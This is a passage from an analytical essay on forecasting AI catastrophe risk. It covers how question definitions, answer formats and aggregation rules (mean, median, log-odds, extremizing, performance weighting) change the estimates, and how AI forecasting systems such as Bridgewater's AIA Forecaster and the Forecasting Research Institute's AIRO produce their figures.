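The effects of the last few differences are hard to separate. A handful of very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median, and the Delphi experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophe. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians, but that would not remove the effects of the choice of respondents and the answer format. Some of the experts had nominated themselves and all rated their own fields, so self-selection may have raised the figures, as it probably did in the 2022 tournament. The format may also have encouraged high answers. An expert with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, while one who believed in a 0.3% chance would have to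 assign a fraction of a point. The experts did not simply spread their points evenly, since that would give a mean severity of 3.0 and the top risks scored about 3.5. Researchers would have to put both questions to the same people to separate these effects.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison with the 2022 tournament, whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and point to their own more lenient definition as a reason for the difference. They report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This supports the view that the threshold accounts for much of the gap.

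People often repeat the result without the definition. The first takeaway on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the 10% figure without explaining what counts as catastrophic. In the press release, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at that level intolerable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because people usually judge risks in those industries by deaths, while a catastrophe as defined in the Delphi study can occur without any deaths.

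### Percentages, odds and time windows

Even when the definition stays the same, the answer format can change an estimate greatly. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

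In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. It first gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Compared with the first answers, the median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

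The institute changed two things at once, so the cause of the drop isn't clear. People often round percentages to multiples of 5 or 10, and many would consider 1% very low. Odds are more familiar from lotteries, where one in a million is ordinary. The examples may also have suggested that extinction should be less likely than a baby growing up to be president. A cleaner experiment would give one group the same examples as percentages and another group odds with everyday examples, such as a one in six chance of rolling a five.

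The absolute estimates collapsed, but the ratio between them changed little. The median for AI-caused extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the extinction risk but almost no fixed view of the total risk.

Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, because many experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But if the format changed their answers by even a thousandth as much, their answers would still differ by a factor of 750. The tournament's background material may also have influenced them. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, which may partly reflect that influence, or just that they had read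 the same literature.

The time window has a smaller effect, but it makes published figures hard to convert from one period to another. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 people in the US, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. If the yearly risk were constant, a 1% chance in 50 years would imply about 2% in 100 years and 10% in 500. Respondents may expect the danger to grow, or they may choose a larger round number when they hear a longer period. Either way, scaling down a forecast for 2100 in proportion to the number of years does not give a reliable forecast for 2030.

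### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Researchers can also misreport answers to their own questions. LEAP's first wave gave experts three and a half pages describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

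A share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. Imagine a panelist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\% .$$

The institute scores forecasts by squared error, which makes 35% her best answer. If it scored the plain distance between forecast and result, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Her answer could therefore be 35% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule, while her own belief stayed at 23%.

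Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and others probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. The published averages may therefore mix answers to different questions.

Choosing the slow scenario as the "best match" also did not necessarily mean expecting everything in it to happen. Even that scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and someone who expected less progress than that would still have had to choose "slow".

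After readers, including titotal, pointed out the error, the institute rewrote the passages to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives researchers a definite result to score forecasts against. titotal proposed asking panelists for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote, so that researchers could score the vote forecast and still see what panelists believe.

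The error affected one of 18 questions, and the institute says other evidence supports its main findings. But it also affects the earlier rough estimate of a 1.9% to 3.9% risk of catastrophe by 2050, which used these answers as weights. If the experts' actual probability of rapid progress were 10%, and the other 13 percentage points went to slow progress, the range would be 1.4% to 3.4%. This change is small compared with the differences between panels.

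### What "caused by AI" means

A forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI also depends on what counts as a cause. If an AI system pursues its own goals and kills people, there is little doubt that AI caused the deaths. Misuse is harder to classify. If a terrorist group creates a virus with help from a chatbot, the chatbot contributed, but the group chose to use it and might have succeeded without it.

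Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon fits two of their categories, weapons and dangerous capabilities. It could also fit two others, competition between developers and failures of governance, which describe earlier causes. If a company rushes out an unsafe model, regulators fail to stop the release, and terrorists use the model to make a virus, the same catastrophe falls into all four categories.

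One of the study's experts asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die. But without the formula, doctors might use an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Those patients could then have missed out on transplants anyway, so it is unclear how many deaths to attribute to the formula.

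The choice of definition can change a forecast even when people agree about the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2050, that the attackers would use AI in 60% of such cases, and that a quarter of these AI-assisted attacks would have failed without AI. The risk of a pandemic involving AI is then 0.6%, but the risk of one that would not have happened without AI is only 0.15%. As AI becomes a normal part of laboratory work, the first figure will approach 1% even if AI makes no difference to whether attackers succeed. Neither figure accounts for pandemics that AI helps to prevent, so to estimate AI's net effect on risk, forecasters would have to compare the total risk with and without AI.

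### What a usable question has to state

To avoid these problems, a question has to specify the event, the threshold, the causal link to AI, the time window and who will decide the answer. One example is "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will a single event kill more than one million people within twelve months, and would it probably not have happened without the use of an AI system, according to a majority of a named panel of investigators?"

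Every part of this wording excludes something. "A single event" leaves out harm that builds up slowly across many hospitals or workplaces. The death threshold leaves out financial collapse and dictatorship, which need separate questions. "Probably not have happened without" leaves out events that AI contributed to but that would probably have happened anyway. A forecaster who thinks AI will mostly help attackers do what they could have done without it should therefore give a much lower estimate than if the question used "involved".

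Forecasters also need to be able to give answers well below 1%. Asking some of them for percentages and others for odds would help show how much the format matters. The investigators need rules for settling disputes, since they may never learn exactly what an AI system contributed. They also need substitutes chosen in advance, because a catastrophe on this scale could kill some of the investigators.

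## How many estimates are combined into one number

To combine a panel's forecasts into one number, LEAP publishes the median, while the Delphi study of 24 risks published the mean. The choice hardly matters on everyday questions. For example, forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80% have a mean of 67% and a median of 70%. But forecasts of an AI catastrophe are mostly small and far apart, so the choice can change the result greatly.

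Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% |
| Trimmed mean (without the lowest and highest) | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 0.37% |

The top figure is almost thirty times the bottom one, and the five people have not changed their minds about anything.

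### Averaging probabilities or odds

The mean is the sum of the *n* probabilities divided by their number:

$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n} .$$

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is the average of their five figures. High forecasts dominate this average. The 40% forecast contributes 8 of the 10.5 percentage points, and without it the mean would be just over 3%.

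The median, or middle estimate, makes sense if everyone is estimating the same thing and is as likely to guess too high as too low. It would not change if the most worried forecaster said 99% instead of 40%. In a small panel, though, the median depends heavily on who takes part. If the forecaster who said 2% drops out, it moves from 2% to 5.25%, the midpoint between 0.5% and 10%.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Trimming is justified if extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights. Discarding them is reasonable when they are typing errors but debatable when a specialist says 40%. Results on ordinary questions provide little basis for choosing among the mean, median and trimmed mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, combined ten forecasts per question and got a Brier score of 0.1140 with the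 mean and 0.1142 with the trimmed mean. The median did about as well, and all three did much better than a single forecast picked at random.

The remaining rule in the table works with odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. To get the geometric mean, one multiplies the forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability:

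$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o} .$$

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, or log-odds. This method suits a panel whose errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, whereas the smaller step barely changes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

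The geometric mean is overly sensitive to very low forecasts. If the lowest of the five forecasters said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 2.3% to 0.15%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 10.5%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters have argued over which average should be the default. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging their log odds gives 3.2%. If one expert deserves complete trust but the reader cannot tell which, the reader should say 5.5%. The 3.2% figure makes more sense if both experts were estimating the same odds and each made an error of unknown direction. The disagreement over AI risk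 looks more like the first case, at least in part, because the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 held different views of how the world works. Averaging their log odds gives a number that follows from neither view.

### Extremizing

Averages of probability forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute part of this to the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If someone should say 99%, their estimate can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this effect, and arguably the mean of the log-odds does too.

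Any method of averaging can also give a forecast that is too close to 50%, because forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence and hold back accordingly. Suppose five people start from even odds and each finds a different piece of evidence that makes the odds 3 to 2. Each says 60%, so the average is 60%. If the five pieces were independent, someone who had them all would multiply the odds to about 7.6 to 1 and say 88%. If the five people had all read the same article, 60% would be right.

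Extremizing tries to recover the bolder forecast by multiplying the combined log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

In the running example the log-odds are −3.74. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −5.61, which is a probability of 0.37%.

Baron and colleagues tried this on the first year of their forecasting tournament, which had 1,973 participants. They used 80 questions with two possible answers, grouped the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise, and looked for the factor that gave each group the best Brier score.

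| Self-rated expertise and rule | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed a larger factor, as expected if its members were more cautious. After the adjustment, it scored better than the experts. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose each factor on the same questions they used to score it. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made it worse. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reduced the risk of overfitting by using a formula with only one adjustable parameter. The formula outperformed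 several widely used rules when applied to more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives the factor from theory instead of fitting it to past questions. The method pushes the average away from the prior, the estimate everyone would have made before seeing any evidence of their own. The paper assumes that each additional forecaster brings less new information than the last. Across all the ways information could be divided among forecasters under that assumption, the factor with the best worst-case performance approaches 1.73 for large panels. Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* applies the idea to log-odds, which the theorem doesn't cover, and tests it on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. All the scores below give recent forecasts more weight.

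| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved yes. Nobody knew that share while the questions were open, so Sevilla recommends the version in that row only where the share is fairly constant over time.

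### Why extremizing may fail for rare events

The usual formula treats 50% as neutral, so it pushes every forecast below 50% towards zero. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show why this can be backwards. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is a bold one, and a forecaster who wanted to make it bolder would raise it. To do that, the formula has to measure distance from the base rate *b*:

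$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + a\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right) .$$

Suppose the five forecasters in the example all started from a base rate of 0.1%. Their combined estimate of 2.3% then means that, on average, they found evidence that multiplied the odds by about 24. Extremizing by 1.5 should therefore raise the estimate to 10.4%, not lower it to 0.37%. If they had started from 10%, the same factor would lower it to 1.1%. The starting point is one of the main things people disagree about for AI catastrophe, so they also disagree about whether extremizing should raise or lower the estimate.

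The size of the correction is just as uncertain. If the five forecasters had wholly independent evidence, multiplying its effects on the odds would give 99.99% from a base rate of 0.1%, or 0.005% from a base rate of 10%. Neither figure is credible, because people who forecast AI risk read many of the same papers and often discuss them with each other. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the proper amount of extremizing depends on how much forecasters' information overlaps. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters share enough information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. A factor that worked for elections and wars is therefore not necessarily right for AI.

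Researchers who tune a factor to minimize the Brier score on ordinary questions learn almost nothing about whether the factor improves forecasts of rare events, because the score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities.

### Weighting forecasters by performance

The rules so far treat all experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do better. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon find out but the experts don't know. For example, specialists in food-borne disease were asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they believe the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

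The analyst then calculates two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how surprising the true answers would be if the expert's probabilities were sound. An expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. If they miss seven out of ten, the expert was either badly wrong about their own knowledge or the victim of a coincidence with odds of about 1 in 110,000. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anybody can be accurate by naming enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight at all:

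$$p = w_1p_1 + \dots + w_np_n, \qquad w_i \propto \text{accuracy}_i \times \text{informativeness}_i .$$

If only the forecasters who said 0.5% and 10% kept any weight after the seed questions were scored, with weights of 70% and 30%, the combined forecast would be 3.35%. With the weights reversed, it would be 7.15%. If a single expert got all the weight, which happens often, the result could be anything from 0.1% to 40%. The rule assumes that people differ in skill and that skill on the seed questions carries over to the question being forecast.

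There is good evidence that experts differ in skill. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. A conventional statistical test would reject about three-quarters of the experts' probabilities as inaccurate. When the researchers randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the gaps between good and bad experts shrank, so luck and fatigue cannot explain the original gaps.

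It is harder to establish whether the weights help on new questions, because the answers the experts were hired to estimate seldom become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore computed the weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. One test used 80% of the questions for the weights. For a study with ten seed questions, this meant trying all 45 ways of holding two back. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies in this test, and in 42 of 49 in the later analysis. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was slightly worse than that of equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54).

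Cooke invented the method, and these tests score it by its own measures. Other researchers got mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that these researchers removed one seed question at a time, which automatically gives more weight to experts who did badly on the question removed. They also cite a test by Eggstaff and colleagues that used a simpler criterion and found that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million overlapping trials.

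The method as a whole seems to work better than chance, but the weights in a given study can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Eight of the experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which three questions the researchers held back.

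Catastrophic AI risk also lacks obvious seed questions. Analysts could ask about benchmark scores, security incidents or the results of safety tests, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. Even with good questions, an expert who knows how quickly models improve may have no particular insight into whether society could contain a disaster. The same difficulty applies to weighting AI forecasters. The method in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns how much weight to give each model from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known.

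### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

Averaging improves accuracy because some people's errors cancel out other people's. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right] .$$

With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. The group is therefore as good as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose number is

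$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} .$$

Four forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more of the same kind helps very little, since a hundred or even a million would count as about 1.25. At a correlation of 0.2, four forecasters count as 2.5. AI models learn from much of the same text, so their correlation may well be closer to 0.8 than to 0.2.

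Even this formula can overstate the benefit of combining forecasts. Researchers measure the correlation by comparing forecasters' errors across many questions, and a correlation ignores any constant error. All four forecasters could therefore overestimate every risk and still have errors with a correlation of zero.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a crowd's advantage over one randomly chosen member is often modest, and distinguishes weakly correlated errors from mere spread among the answers. An average can also be less accurate than the best individual. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a test in which people and 20 AI models ranked business ventures by their prospects, the best model did better than every combination of evaluators, but it could be identified only after the outcomes were known. A panel on AI catastrophe has no such outcomes, so averaging may be sensible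 even if one member's forecast is better than the average.

### What calibration does and does not justify

The choice of rule matters even when every forecaster on a panel is calibrated, because their average can still be untrustworthy. Guo and colleagues give a simple example in which two calibrated forecasters predict rain over a period divided into three equal parts.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
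|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Forecaster B | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Share of days with rain | 67% | 0% | 67% |

Forecaster A is calibrated because it rains on a third of the days in the first two parts combined, when A forecasts 33%, and on two-thirds of the days in the last part, when A forecasts 67%. Forecaster B is calibrated for the same reason, with the order of the parts reversed. Both forecast 33% in the middle part, when it never rains. In the first and last parts their forecasts average 50%, but it rains on two-thirds of the days. The average is therefore wrong in every part, although both forecasters are calibrated.

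In this example, someone who sees both forecasts and knows that both people are calibrated can work out the bottom row exactly. Usually the forecasts leave several possibilities open, and in those cases Guo and colleagues look for the decision with the best guaranteed result. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) study when calibrated experts' forecasts can be combined into forecasts that are more informative and still calibrated. Their method requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs and what each expert tends to report in it, as a hospital might after years of keeping records.

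In both papers, the information comes from the pattern of forecasts over many similar cases. A panel that answers once about one possible catastrophe provides no such pattern, and its members have never shown that they are calibrated on events of this kind. Their calibration on other questions is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't tell us whether to use the mean or the median, or how much to extremize the result.

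### One number or the whole distribution

A government with five estimates of a risk still needs one probability to decide how much to spend on prevention. If it cannot tell which forecaster is right, it can use the mean, and the spread around that mean does not affect a single decision about a single event. One number is also easy to score and to track from year to year. When researchers publish only a range, readers tend to pick the end closer to what they already believed.

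But the spread of the forecasts matters when deciding whether to do more research. If all five forecasters said 10.5%, further research might not change the government's plans much. If their forecasts averaged 10.5% but ranged from 0.1% to 40%, learning who is right could raise the estimated risk about fourfold or cut it about a hundredfold. A median of 2% also doesn't show whether everyone said 2% or hardly anyone did.

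For quantities such as a death toll, averaging experts' whole distributions also gives a better single estimate than averaging their medians. On the salmonella question, where the true figure was 200, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions with equal weights. They also warn against averaging the ends of ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

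The better practice is to publish the individual forecasts along with a combined figure, and to choose the rule for combining them before seeing the forecasts, so that nobody can pick the result they prefer. The forecasting group Samotsvety came close to this when it estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. It used the geometric mean of odds to combine six forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% into 9.7%. It also listed all six, so readers can calculate the median (13%) or the mean (17.3%) if they prefer.

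## How AI systems are used to forecast catastrophe

AI forecasting systems also combine several forecasts, but these can all come from a single model, since its answers vary from run to run. Companies have built such systems mainly for questions that resolve soon, such as those about elections and financial markets. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI models to make weekly forecasts of catastrophe.

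### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster usually consists of a general-purpose language model and a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether respiratory infections in the US would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of the task. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated a 7% chance and cited 212 sources.

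To reach its estimate, the system split the question into four conditions that would all have to hold. Someone would have to develop protection against more than 200 viruses, get it through trials in time, persuade people to use it against a mild illness, and measure the result in a country that doesn't routinely count colds. If each condition had an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because all three forecasters may have relied on the same facts.

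*AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes the later steps in more detail. Ten agents research each question independently. Each agent runs a series of searches, using the results of one to choose the next, and then gives a probability with its reasons. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten, for example over a base rate, and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts.

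The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Bridgewater's researchers found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%. For example, a model may answer 60% when the evidence supports 85%. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on people's ratings of model answers. To correct for it, they move the forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by 1.73, a factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived for large panels. A 60% forecast becomes 67%.

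The researchers measured how much each step helped on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Ten forecasts and a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten forecasts, corrected | 0.1076 |

The full system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the correction is applied. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own without new searches scored 0.1168, which is worse than the plain average. The researchers found that such supervisors gave too much weight to outliers.

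They also compared the full system with other forecasters and added a harder test based on 322 prediction markets. They asked the system each market's question as of five different dates, for a total of 1,610 questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Public (median) | 0.1451 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | – |
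| Bridgewater's system | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Market price | – | 0.1106 |

The system's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant, and its forecasts scored worse than the market prices. But a weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market prices, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, slightly better than the prices alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices did not fully reflect.

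When a model is tested on past events, information about the outcome can leak to it. For example, a search for analysis of Google's share price can return an article written after the forecast date. Bridgewater's researchers used another model to detect leaks. They checked 502 search results by hand and found that it had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. They then replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags, and the average score hardly changed (0.1159 to 0.1166). Leaks that the detector missed could still have affected the score.

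A smaller live test avoids the problem because the system made its forecasts before the outcomes happened. On 64 markets that closed shortly afterwards, the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

These tests don't show that the whole procedure is suited to forecasting catastrophes. The correction would turn a 6% forecast of catastrophe into 0.8%. On ordinary questions, it helped most with forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, which gives little reason to apply it to very small probabilities.

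### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. As forecasters, it uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model does its own web research, and the institute publishes each forecast and the unweighted median of the four.

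Four AI systems estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two estimates add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. Using the mean instead of the median therefore makes little difference here, unlike on many human panels.

The models forecast several kinds of harm over periods from six months to the end of the century. The main forecast is of a global catastrophe whose proximate cause is AI. Separate questions cover catastrophes from any cause and AI-enabled human disempowerment. AIRO also forecasts the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against human intentions. For these, each threshold of deaths has an equivalent in illness or economic damage. For example, 100,000 deaths is treated as equivalent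 to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death.

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that automation makes it practical to collect far more forecasts, because models can cover many outcomes, dates and thresholds without getting tired. Models can also update their forecasts quickly in response to news and advances in AI. A model recently matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute cites as a reason to take these forecasts seriously. On AIRO's project page, the institute calls the method a promising supplement to human forecasts.

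There is a strong case that AI systems can forecast faster and at lower cost than human panels. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a human superforecasting team costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. At FutureSearch's $8 per forecast, four models could answer 50 questions for $1,600. Researchers can also ask a model the same question every week, and it will have no memory of its earlier answers, whereas human panelists may remember theirs and want to appear consistent.

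### The launch figures as yearly risks

To compare periods of different lengths, we can convert the cumulative probabilities from 10 September 2026 into average yearly risks. If the cumulative risk rises from *P*₁ to *P*₂ over *t* years, the average yearly risk among worlds that have avoided catastrophe so far is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1-P_2}{1-P_1}\right)^{1/t} .$$

| Period ending | Cumulative risk, any cause | Cumulative risk, caused by AI | Yearly risk from AI since the previous row |
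|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The forecast yearly risk from AI rises about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. The early rise makes sense only if the AI systems of 2026 and 2027 are almost incapable of causing such a catastrophe and their successors before 2031 are much more dangerous. The doubling after 2030 requires that AI's abilities, or its control over weapons and infrastructure, grow faster than society's protections.

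The average yearly risk may fall after 2050 because the forecasts assume better safeguards by then, but uncertainty about how dangerous AI is could also produce the fall. Suppose that after 2030 AI is harmless in 85.5% of possible futures and carries a constant yearly risk of 2.4% in the other 14.5%. Together with the 0.47% risk before 2031, this gives a cumulative risk of 6.0% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which matches AIRO's figures. The average yearly risk falls even if AI becomes no safer, because a world that reaches 2050 without a catastrophe is more likely to be one where AI is harmless.

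The figures for other causes look less coherent. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 0.03% for the first year and an average of about 0.18% a year from then until 2030. It is hard to see why nuclear war or a natural pandemic should become six times as likely in late 2027. The subtraction is only approximate because the figures are medians, and the remainder may include some AI-assisted attacks in which AI is not the proximate cause. But the models may also give very low numbers when the deadline is close, in which case the first-year figure for AI may be too low as well.

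The models' forecasts differ from those of the institute's expert panel mainly on AI. The risk from AI by 2050 is 6% in AIRO's forecasts and 2% in the panel's, while the same subtraction leaves similar amounts for other causes, 2.5 percentage points in AIRO's and 2.2 in the panel's. Question wording probably does not explain much of the difference, because the panel's question, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, was about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which is close to AIRO's "proximate cause".

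### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also has the models forecast the highest ECI score that any model will reach six months later. At launch, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed faster progress, with the top score reaching a level that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

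Slower progress should then lower the forecast. If the factor of 1.42 is typical of the upper half of possible scores, the lower half must average 0.58 times the original forecast, or 0.27%, to keep the overall average at 0.47%. The risk after half a year of faster progress would thus be about 2.4 times the risk after half a year of slower progress.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the institute found AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasters he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

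As with the expert panel's conditional forecasts, faster progress may not cause all the extra risk. A high ECI score in March 2027 might result from a race between companies that also cut back on safety testing. The extra risk would then come partly from the cuts, so slowing progress without restoring the tests might not remove it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

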